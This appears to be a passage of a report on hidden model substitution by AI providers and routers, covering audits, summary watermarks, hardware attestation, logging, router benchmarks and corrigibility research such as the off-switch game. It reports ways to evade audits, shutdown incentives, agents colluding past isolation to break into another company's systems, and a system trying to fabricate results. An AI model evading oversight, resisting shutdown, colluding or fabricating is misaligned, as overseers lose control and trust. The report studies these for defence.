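| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
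| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows a serious gap that remained even with 400 requests. A provider could keep running an old release to save money and, depending on how it ran that release, this audit might almost never detect it. This matters because two releases that choose similar words may not be equally good at finding a break clause.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took between two and eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). An operator could therefore run it every day, but only on models with public weights.

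### A watermark in the reasoning summary

An auditor can test a closed model if the provider cooperates in advance. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the reasoning summary, a short account that some services show of the model's hidden reasoning. For each model, the auditor selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes those words more likely to appear in summaries. The provider runs the add-on whenever it writes a summary, but never learns which words the auditor selected.

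The auditor later counts the words from the list. A 200-token summary might contain 60 of them by chance, or 100 with the add-on. A summary with only 62 probably came from a different model.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught an average of 99.9% of substituted summaries in mathematics, 100% in programming and 97.5% in general problem-solving. It checks each summary separately, so it can also catch rare substitutions. If a substitute wrote 50 of 1,000 general problem-solving summaries, the auditor would, on average, flag about 49 of them, along with nine or ten genuine ones. The main tests used small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

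A provider can weaken the signal by rewriting the summaries. Bilingual rewriting cut average detection to 79%. A provider can also train a substitute to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the imitations passed. A larger problem is that the watermark covers only the summary, so a provider could pass the audit by using the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

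### What hardware can prove

Some processors can produce evidence of what software they are running. They isolate a program in a trusted execution environment, which is designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a customer can trace to the chip's manufacturer.

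The customer first sends a random number, so that the provider cannot reuse old evidence. The hardware returns a fingerprint of the loaded software, signed together with that number. The customer sends a prompt only after checking that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches the expected software. The model company Cohere offers this for one of its products, according to its *Remote Attestation*. Cohere explains elsewhere that, on some of its machines, the fingerprint covers the operating system and the software and configuration that run the model, and the GPU supplies evidence of its own firmware.

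The fingerprint does not automatically include the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in such environments, notes that ordinary attestation measures the machine's state at launch. To cover the weights, Tinfoil publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, ties it to the server, and lets the customer's software check it on each request. Without a step like this, a customer could confirm that the right program was running but not which model it had loaded.

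Attestation also does not show that the software does what the operator wants. If the measured program includes a router that sends long requests to a cheaper model, attestation confirms only that the router is genuine.

The evidence also depends on the manufacturer. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a server extracted the keys used for attestation, and Intel (2025) says its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. A provider has physical access to its own servers, so attestation works better against a careless provider or a remote intruder than against a provider determined to commit fraud.

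The main barrier is that the provider has to buy suitable hardware and offer the service. Speed is a smaller obstacle. When Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by less than 3% and increased the time to the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

An operator can also ask for evidence from the gateway. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) puts the part of the gateway that chooses models inside a trusted execution environment and gives it a contract from the client. The contract lists the models that may be tried first, the fallbacks, and the failures that permit each fallback. The law firm could require Heron Large first and allow Heron Small only after a timeout. If the gateway went straight to Heron Small because the budget had run out, the firm's software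 would reject the result, even though the contract lists Heron Small as a fallback.

In Wang and Tian's measurements, this added less than half a millisecond to 95% of requests. It cannot show what the provider ran after the gateway contacted the right endpoint, so it solves the firm's problem with the budget rule but does not protect against a dishonest provider.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust either the provider or the chip maker. In Song's design, the provider publishes a commitment to its model and supplies a proof with each response, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Producing a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes producing the proof take about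 6.6 times as much work. For now, attestation is more practical for an operator whose provider is willing to support it.

### Four ways to handle a replacement

Detection comes after the fact, so an operator also needs a rule for when the chosen model cannot answer or is not allowed to. The software can fail closed (return an error), ask someone for permission to use another model, replace the model and announce it, or replace it silently.

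Suppose Heron Large fails on 1% of 10,000 daily requests, the application times out after 30 seconds, and Heron Small answers in 5 seconds and independently fails 1% of the time.

| Rule | Requests without an answer | Delay when Heron Large fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 100 a day | 30 seconds, then an error |
| Ask | Between 1 and 100, depending on who is there to reply | 35 seconds plus the wait for a reply |
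| Announce | 1 a day | 35 seconds |
| Replace silently | 1 a day | 35 seconds |

Announcing a model replacement doesn't make a service slower or less available than replacing the model silently, so an operator who replaces models only to keep a service running can announce it without undermining that goal. Silent replacement can spare users an interruption, and Anthropic argued after the launch of Fable 5 that hiding a safeguard also makes it harder to probe.

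A fallback helps less if both models depend on the same supplier, because an outage may stop both. The fallback model can also be overloaded. In that case Anthropic's API returns the original refusal, so an application with a fallback still needs code to handle requests that no model answers.

Failing closed suits work where an answer from an untested model is worse than no answer, such as the lease review. The operator can enforce it in the application by listing the acceptable models and rejecting responses from any other model. The firm still pays for rejected answers, and the check works only if the response reports the model's name correctly. The list should contain exact versions, because a request that uses an alias may return the full version name.

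Asking works when someone is at the keyboard, as with Gemini CLI's consent prompt. An overnight job needs a time limit on waiting for a reply, after which it should follow one of the other rules. An announcement has to reach the person who relies on the answer before they act on it. For the law firm, it should appear in a line above the lease summary rather than in a field that only the developer can read.

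Operators also need a rule for answers that change models partway through. Wang and Tian's gateway allows a fallback only before the first words reach the client. Anthropic's API lets the substitute model continue a half-finished stream, which is faster but produces an answer written by two models. A firm that has approved only one of those models should discard the whole answer.

### The minimum log

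Wang and Tian point out that a gateway usually writes the records that explain and justify its own decisions. An operator should therefore keep a separate log in the application, or at least in a layer that cannot replace the model. Some operators may also have a legal duty to keep logs, but even one who has none needs these entries to reconstruct a replacement:

| Entry | What it allows the operator to establish |
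|---|---|
| Time and request ID | Which of the provider's records to ask for |
| Requested model and settings, and the layer that set them | Whether anyone made an explicit choice, and who |
| Served model's exact version, and the endpoint | Whether an alias or a supplier changed |
| Every attempt in order, with its outcome | Whether the chosen model had a chance to answer |
| Reason for each switch | Whether cost, capacity or safety caused it |
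| Name displayed to the user, and any notice | Whether the override was silent |
| Tokens and charge for each attempt | Whether the bill matches the served model |

The software should log every request, including those without a handoff marker, and fill in the served model after the stream ends. The log does not need to store the prompt or the answer, which matters for a firm with confidential files. If the provider or gateway leaves out a value, the software should record it as unknown rather than copy it from the request, because a copied model name would hide the replacement the operator is looking for.

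In the lease example, the entry would show Heron Large as the model requested and displayed, Heron Small as the model served and billed, and the daily budget as the reason for the switch. It would also show that no notice was given. Anyone investigating the missed break clause could then start with the budget rule instead of the lawyer's memory of what was on the screen.

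## Does the optimizer know better than the person who chose?

An administrator could defend replacing Heron Large by arguing that software picks models better than people do. If so, an operator who insists on a favourite model may be paying more for worse answers. Researchers have tested the claim by comparing routers with fixed choices of model. Economists have studied the similar question of what happens when managers overrule an algorithm.

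### Routers against a single model

To test routers, researchers run every model in a pool on every question and record which answers are right. They then compute the score of the best single model and the score of an oracle, an imaginary router that knows all the results in advance and picks a model that was right whenever there was one. If the best single model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and at least one model is right on 95, a router that scores 83 gains 3 of the 15 possible points over the best single model.

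*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of the oracle, and the top five were only 0.22 points apart on average. One of the leading methods looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Giving eight routers 13 times as much training data, a larger text encoder and more thorough training raised their accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

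The oracle is a slightly unfair standard because some right answers are luck. If ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets it right and the oracle is scored as correct. A router that must choose one model in advance can do no better than 10%. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, estimated this effect at 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 points on three tests. Luck probably explains only a small part of the gap. When Lu and colleagues relabelled one of their benchmarks using the majority result of ten answers, about 93% of the gap remained.

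Operators care less about how a router compares with the oracle than about how it compares with the model they would otherwise use. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the best overall. The best routers beat GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers never matched GPT-5's accuracy. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% lower, though it chose from its own pool of models, which the researchers could not change.

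*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested routing among eight much smaller models and found that the best router captured only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. A stricter analysis that corrected for choosing the best of eleven policies after the fact could not confirm that any of them beat the best single model. The tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a modest gain would have been hard to confirm.

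These comparisons put routers at a disadvantage in one respect, because researchers identify the best single model with hindsight, whereas a real person may have chosen an outdated or needlessly expensive one. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that on one widely used benchmark, 94.7% of questions had equally good models at different prices. Someone who always uses the most expensive model will therefore often pay more without getting a better answer. But routers also overspend. When the budget was generous, several of them sent nearly every question to GPT-4, although the oracle needed it for fewer than 20%.

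A careful person can capture much of the benefit of routing without a router. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models on 294 questions covering seven types of task in three languages. A fixed table that assigned models to kinds of question in advance answered 262 correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. After accounting for task type and language, Lee found only 6 more questions that a router could have gained by choosing a model for each request. Lee built the table from the same questions used to score it, which inflates its score. Still, a developer who tests several models on leases and hardcodes the best one is making the same kind of choice for one type of task. A router that overrides that choice can add little and may undo the benefit of the developer's testing.

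### Hard and unfamiliar requests

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, tested 12 routers on about 8,400 questions. They called a question hard if no more than 4 of 42 models answered it correctly. The results for five of the routers were:

| Router | All questions | Easy | Hard | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 27.5% | $14.02 |
| Microsoft's model-router | 68.1% | 93.3% | 17.9% | $0.54 |
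| Not Diamond | 68.0% | 92.5% | 15.1% | $9.34 |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | 95.9% | 7.1% | $0.15 |
| RouteLLM | 47.0% | 79.8% | 2.0% | $0.27 |

The study counts GPT-5 as a router. The routers chose from different pools of models, so their scores reflect the models as well as the routing. MIRT-BERT did slightly better than GPT-5 on easy questions for less than 2% of the cost, but it got about a quarter as many hard questions right.

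Newer routers do better overall. A later version of the leaderboard, published by RouteWorks, lists one with 76.4% accuracy at $0.18 per 1,000 questions. That figure is a reason for an operator to test the router on their own work, where results may differ because companies can tune their products to a leaderboard.

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers struggle with hard questions because they mostly learn which models are strong in general and pick those models whether a question is easy or hard. Hard questions, by a slightly different definition, made up between 9% and 43% of the questions in *The Routing Plateau*'s benchmarks but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, on questions that at most three of 20 small models could answer, two leading routers were right only about 24% of the time. An operator who has found by testing that an unfashionable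 model handles an unusual job well knows the kind of thing these routers fail to learn.

Unfamiliar subjects affect some routers much more than others. *LLM Router* (2026) compares routers trained only on science and technology questions with the same designs trained on a full mixture. On humanities and social science questions, the narrowly trained routers lost 0.4 to 5.7 points.

Some routers choose a model by a request's category instead of its difficulty. In tests from *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), one router sent every coding and mathematics question to the strongest model, however simple. It sent jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, to weaker models that were less able to resist them.

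The prompt may not contain the information a router needs to choose a model. Manifest, a gateway company, explains in *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* why it withdrew its router after four months and about 7,000 users. A request to improve a project's tests is easy if the project is a personal web page and extremely hard if it is the Linux kernel, but the router must choose before any model has examined the project.

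Manifest also found that switching models loses the 75% to 90% discount that providers give for rereading cached text. Suppose a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens. Rereading it with a strong model priced at $5 per million tokens, with a 90% discount for cached text, costs 5 cents. Switching to a model priced at $1 per million, which has no cached copy, costs 10 cents, twice as much for the same input.

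A strong model is not necessarily a good router. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) describes a test in which eight models each chose which model should do a set of coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best coder of the eight and the worst at choosing. This is a reason to be wary of letting an orchestrator replace the model a person specified in a subagent's definition.

### Better on average, worse on leases

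A router can raise average quality and still make one operator's work worse. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 requests a day, all from customers who chose Heron Large, and 50 of them are the law firm's leases. The provider then lets a router choose:

| | Heron Large for everything | Router |
|---|---|---|
| 950 other requests | 855 right | 874 right |
| 50 leases | 48 right | 40 right |
| All 1,000 | 903 right | 914 right |

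The provider can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.4%, but the firm now gets ten leases wrong each day instead of two. Other errors fell by 19 a day, so the change looks worthwhile if all errors count equally. If a lease error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an ordinary one, total harm has increased. Even if it has not, the firm is worse off, because the benefit goes to other customers.

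*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a real router whose performance varied even more between tasks. A very small model was the correct choice for about 79% of the general test prompts, and the router sent it nearly all of them. The router scored 78.7% on those prompts, 7.9 points below the oracle, but only 39.2% on medical exam questions, about 44 points below the oracle. Someone who had seen only the first result might have thought the router was good enough for medical use.

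The acceptable loss of quality depends on how much harm an error does. In *RouterArena*'s results, replacing GPT-5 with Microsoft's router saves $13.48 per 1,000 questions and adds 59 wrong answers, so the operator saves about 23 cents for each extra error. That saving is worth the errors when the system is suggesting film titles, but far too small when it is finding break clauses.

A vendor's headline figure rarely shows how a router would perform on a particular operator's work. LiteLLM advertises that its router keeps 97.1% of Claude Opus 5's quality at 40.4% lower cost, based on 220 prompts. On about 8,400 questions from *RouterArena*, it reports 87.3% of the quality at 74.5% lower cost. Taken at face value, the larger test implies that for every 1,000 questions, the router makes 99 more errors and saves $6.30, or about 6 cents per extra error. Neither test measured how the router would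 handle a law firm's leases.

### When managers overrule an algorithm

The best-known field evidence favours the algorithm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers saw whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire anyone they liked. Relying on the test increased the average time new workers stayed by about 15%.

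The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone from the middle group over an applicant from the top group. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average, even when their applicants were similar. If managers had been using valuable private information, such as an impression from an interview, their exceptions should have improved the results. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes. Their main measure was how long people stayed, which is only part of what makes a good employee. An average also does not show that every exception was wrong.

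*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. For those products, past sales are a poor guide, and a merchant may know something that is not yet in the data. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. In two field experiments there, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues also found that some interventions helped and others did harm.

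People can also stop rare failures that have little effect on an average. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe two pricing algorithms that nobody was supervising in *Believing in Analytics*. One priced a textbook at $23 million. The other offered thousands of products for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

These studies only partly support a router's owner. The hiring test predicted performance in the job the firms were filling, and the firms measured that performance afterwards. A general-purpose router usually has no such record for leases. The roles may even be reversed. The law firm's choice of Heron Large is a fixed rule based on tested results, as the hiring test was. The router departs from that rule case by case after a quick reading of each request, much as the managers did. The lesson from the hiring study may therefore be to trust whichever side has measured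 results for the task, whether person or software.

### What the optimizer cannot see

Some selections deserve little deference. A developer may have copied a model's name from a tutorial two years ago, and a user may pick the most expensive model because it sounds safest. Many ChatGPT users never changed the default, so a saved model name may not reflect a decision. In such cases a decent router could well choose better.

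Other selections express requirements that no quality score contains:

| Reason for the selection | What a replacement could break, even with better answers |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A researcher can no longer repeat an earlier result |
| Data location | Files go to a country or supplier that a contract forbids |
| A fixed evaluation | The score no longer measures the model it names |
| Prior approval | A safety or legal review covered a different model |
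| Prompts written for one model | Instructions that worked before produce a different format |

Results are hard to reproduce even when the model stays the same. When Lee ran the same 14 models on the same questions a second time, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, 5.37% of the results changed between right and wrong. This noise already complicates testing whether a change to the prompt helped, and a researcher could easily mistake the effect of an unreported model change for the effect of the prompt.

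A more accurate router would not have helped the Cursor user who objected to Grok's owner, or the education company that had to review each new DeepSeek model.

A habit and a legal requirement can look identical in a request, since both appear only as a model's name. An exact version number, unlike an alias, weakly suggests that somebody chose carefully. Otherwise, the operator has to state the reason or the software has to ask for it. If neither is possible, the software should weigh the harm each mistake could do. Respecting a habit wastes some money, which the operator can see on the bill. Overriding a rule about data location could break a contract, and deleting the answer afterwards would not undo the transfer of the files.

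### Who pays for the computation

Whoever runs the router often has their own interest in which model it picks. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests. Each costs the provider 5 cents on a large model and half a cent on a small one. Sending them all to the small model cuts the provider's costs from $15 to $1.50. The subscriber still pays $20 and gets any extra errors the small model makes.

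When customers pay for each token, the incentive can reverse. If the provider keeps 30% of a request's price as profit, it earns 15 cents from a 50-cent answer and 1.5 cents from a 5-cent one. It has little reason to correct a router that picks expensive models unnecessarily, as several routers did in the tests by Lai and colleagues. A shortage of computing power can outweigh this incentive, because a busy provider may prefer to serve ten small requests rather than one large one.

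A router's owner can favour itself through the weight it gives to cost, without falsifying any quality scores. The leaderboard in *RouterArena* combines accuracy and cost, with a weight that users can change. When accuracy counts 100 times as much as cost, GPT-5 ranks first of 12 routers. At 10 to 1 it ranks fifth, and when the two count equally it ranks last. Its accuracy and price are the same in all three rankings. If a provider sets the weight and keeps the savings, the model it describes as best for a request may only be best for the provider.

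These incentives do not prove that any company has acted on them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 router actually increased the use of costly reasoning models. But an operator can't tell from a good average score whether the weight on cost suits them. This is less of a problem with routers that operators run themselves, although a finance department that sets the weight may still save money in ways that leave the lawyers worse off.

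### What would justify an override

To justify replacing the operator's chosen model on grounds of quality or cost, the router's owner needs to compare it with the replacement on the operator's own kind of task. The comparison should use requests that the router was not trained on. Both models should run with the operator's actual prompt and settings, because a prompt written for one model may work less well with the other.

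The test also has to be large enough. Suppose two models get different results on 10% of leases and one is 2 percentage points better overall. The firm would need to run both on about 2,000 leases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 leases a day, that takes 40 days. A provider with thousands of customers can easily collect 2,000 requests in total, but it will seldom have 2,000 from one customer with reliable records of which answers were right.

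The same arithmetic limits what the operator can claim. If Heron Large read 192 of 200 test leases correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 92% to 98%. The firm knows the model is good enough for the job but doesn't know whether it is the best available. If a cheaper model proved just as accurate on leases, the firm would have no good reason to refuse it unless it had some further requirement.

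So the evidence should also cover the harm that errors could cause and any requirements the quality score leaves out. Someone who doesn't profit from the switch should be able to check the results. An override made for safety reasons needs a different justification.

A router's owner who has all this evidence can usually show it to the operator and propose the change. Overriding the operator without asking is easier to defend when nobody is available to decide and a delay would do more harm than a weaker answer, such as during an outage at night. The law firm's budget rule met neither standard, because nobody had tested Heron Small on leases and the lawyer could have waited for the next day's budget.

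## Can a system be corrected if it can replace its operator's choices?

Suppose the law firm finds out about the missed break clause and tells its developer to put the leases back on Heron Large. The developer finds nothing to change, because the code already names Heron Large. The firm has found a fault and chosen a remedy but failed to apply it, even though no model has resisted and Heron Small would stop at once if someone switched it off.

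A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, change or shutdown by the people responsible for it and does not work against them. AI safety researchers developed the idea for a single agent far more capable than any that existed at the time. It also helps to explain what has gone wrong at the law firm, though a budget rule is very different from such an agent.

### One agent and its off button

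Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

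*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists several reasons why developers need to be able to correct a system. They may give it the wrong goal, it may draw the wrong lesson from its training examples, or they may change their minds.

Correcting an agent is difficult because it usually does better by its own goal if it keeps running. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if it keeps working and 2 if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Its expected score is 6. If blocking access to the button lowers its score by 1 point but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 8.2. Setting the score for shutdown above 10 creates the opposite problem, because the agent then gains by getting itself shut down, perhaps by frightening its programmers.

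Soares and colleagues examined a scheme meant to remove both incentives. On shutdown, the agent receives the score it would have expected without the shutdown. But suppose the agent is running a building project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button takes a little extra work. The agent's expected score is the same whether or not they would halt, so it has no reason to do that work, and pressing the button stops the agent while the machines keep running.

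The scheme also rewards an odd kind of cheating. If the agent scores 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, its expected score is 5. It can raise that to 10 by building an arm that presses the button after tails. When the button is pressed, the scheme gives the agent the score it would expect if nobody pressed it, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads.

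Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives one for agents that always put a small set of safety values above performance, including when they copy themselves. Strict priority protects those values better than a bonus would, just as a hard constraint better protects an operator's chosen model, because a large enough performance gain can outweigh a bonus. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Perez cites a proof by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon that no ordinary score can express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command", because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward.

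*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### What it takes to correct a stack

An operator can correct a system only if they can see accurately what is running, their control takes effect, and no component undoes the change.

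People need an accurate view of the system because they try to fix what they believe is broken. The firm's screen shows Heron Large, so the developer might spend a week rewriting Heron Large's instructions and leave the budget rule untouched. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests that effective oversight may require transparency about the system. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. A wrong label influences instructions even if nobody intends it, because a lawyer who already sees "Heron Large" on the screen has no reason to ask for it.

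A person can notice a fault and still have no working control to correct it. For example, setting Claude Code's ordinary variable for subagents only changes a default. Perez distinguishes the authority to stop a system from the technical capacity to stop it, and used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In cases where someone could have, mostly legal or institutional authority was missing for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agents. The law firm doesn't fit this pattern, because its harm is informational but it lacks technical capacity. It has the right to choose the model, but its developer cannot change a rule in the gateway.

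A control that works may also be undone later. The Cursor user with the $50 limit had disabled Grok, and the editor turned it back on. Or suppose the law firm's administrator deletes the budget rule by hand, but a nightly job restores it from an old copy of the gateway's settings. The next time Heron Large's budget runs out, the gateway sends the leases to Heron Small again, even though everyone believes the problem is solved.

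*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) gives a similar list of requirements for systems made of competing modules. People must be able to observe how the system divides its resources and to detect drift, and the system must move in the intended direction when they intervene. A system that stays rigid or swings wildly after an intervention fails the third requirement. The list does not separately require that a correction last. That requirement matters more in a stack, where several people can change the settings without telling each other.

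The law firm's budget rule fails on all three counts even though it works as designed. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes this danger in automation generally. A system acts appropriately for its representation of the world, but that representation is wrong and the system cannot detect the error. The budget rule is appropriate if Heron Small reads leases well enough. It can also replace the developer's choice, and it does so without notifying anyone.

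### Correctable parts, uncorrectable whole

Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model. If a model writes "I refuse to shut down", the sentence has no effect unless a program acts on it. For the same reason, a model that accepts a correction cannot ensure that the rest of the system applies it.

Suppose the firm can't reach the gateway's administrator, so it adds an instruction telling Heron Small to decline any lease. When Heron Small follows that instruction, the gateway may treat the refusal as a failure and send the lease to the next model on its fallback list, perhaps an even smaller one.

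*Corrigibility* requires new systems to be correctable too, which assumes that an agent creates them and could build them properly. A stack usually has no single creator. The firm's developer, the gateway's administrator and the model's provider each added a layer for their own reasons. Perez writes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. Scheduled tasks and instructions already sent may carry on after a halt. If the law firm closes its application at noon, leases waiting in the gateway's queue may still go to Heron Small at one o'clock.

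A stack of layers can be unreliable even when each layer is reliable. If a correction must pass through five layers, and each independently preserves it 95% of the time, it reaches the end intact only about 77% of the time.

Research on groups of AI agents raises the same problem for alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents can still behave in ways nobody wants. It also concedes that the studies it cites define alignment differently, and that none of them first showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Perez recounts a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards set up a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Of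 these, 700 helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The case shows what a group of agents can do, but it doesn't show that each agent would have been safe alone.

The claim about correction needs less evidence, because one gateway that treats a correctable model's refusal as a failure is enough to show that a system made of correctable parts may not be correctable as a whole.

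A system's structure can also compensate for unreliable components. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which the agents that check and evaluate work see different information from one another, and software enforces this separation so that it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. Given an impossible research task, the system at first tried to fabricate a result, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives. A single task is weak evidence, but the principle applies to the law firm. The firm doesn't need to make the gateway corrigible if its own application can reject any lease summary from the wrong model.

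### When an optimizer should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would achieve that.

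An optimizer that is thinking of replacing the firm's model is in a similar position. Suppose the replacement would gain the firm 1 unit of value with probability 0.7 and lose it 2 units with probability 0.3. Keeping the chosen model is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Replace without asking: (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 2) = 0.1
- Ask someone who always judges rightly: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

Asking is worth more because the person blocks every bad replacement. Real people make mistakes, so let p be the probability that the person judges a replacement correctly. They then approve a good one with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, which makes asking worth

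(0.7 × p) − (0.3 × 2 × (1 − p)) = 1.3p − 0.6

This exceeds 0.1 when p is above about 0.54, so the person only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. But a person whose answers are unrelated to the facts is never worth asking here. If they approve half of all replacements at random, asking is worth 0.05, half as much as acting.

The result changes if the optimizer is certain of the gain. Acting is then worth 1 and asking is worth p, which can equal 1 but never exceed it. The table shows how accurate a person must be before asking beats acting, for different levels of confidence:

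| Optimizer's estimate of the chance of a gain | Value it expects from acting | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | above 54% |
| 90% | 0.70 | above 82% |
| 95% | 0.85 | above 90% |
| 99% | 0.97 | above 98% |
| 100% | 1.00 | asking never beats acting |

These thresholds depend on the optimizer's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose the true chance of a gain is 70%, the optimizer puts it at 95%, and the firm's developer judges correctly 90% of the time. The optimizer acts without asking and gets 0.1 on average, when asking would have got 0.57. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot dealing with an imperfect human keeps its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

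The game leaves out several things that matter for a router, including the burden of interrupting the developer. If an interruption reduces the payoff by 0.5, consulting the developer about one lease is worth only 0.07, which is less than acting without asking. The router's owner can avoid most of this loss by asking once about all leases instead of about each one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices, in which an AI learns to defer when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe.

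The optimizer may also have information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that always deferring can be optimal if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human observes. A router that sees current prices and server load does not meet that condition. If it includes this information when it asks the person, they both have the same information and the router can safely defer again.

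A more serious gap is that the robot in the game has no interests of its own. A provider that runs a router may keep the savings while its customer bears the errors. If the optimizer counts only a quarter of the customer's loss, a bad replacement counts as a loss of 0.5 instead of 2, and the optimizer gains by asking only if the person is right more than 82% of the time. It could represent its uncertainty accurately and still have too little reason to ask.

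Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a further limit: in their setup, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A router that learns from customers' ratings has another source, because it can replace the operator's chosen model and then see how customers react.

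### When disobeying an order helps

The case for overriding people is that their orders are sometimes mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot an order at every step. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. An obedient robot carries out every order, while the alternative robot infers the human's preferences from the orders so far and does what best satisfies them.

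Suppose a user picks an expensive model for everything, including spelling corrections, though they would rather save money on trivial jobs. An obedient system wastes money on the spelling corrections, but a system that has learned how the user trades quality against cost can use a cheaper model for them. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better whenever the human is imperfect. The hiring managers made worse hires by overruling a test, which suggests that such imperfection is common.

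As the robot learns, it obeys less. Eventually it follows an order only if the order is the best available. Certainty causes the same loss of deference in the Off-Switch Game. This loss is desirable only if what the robot has learned is true.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot an incorrect model of what the human could care about. When the model left out things that mattered, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

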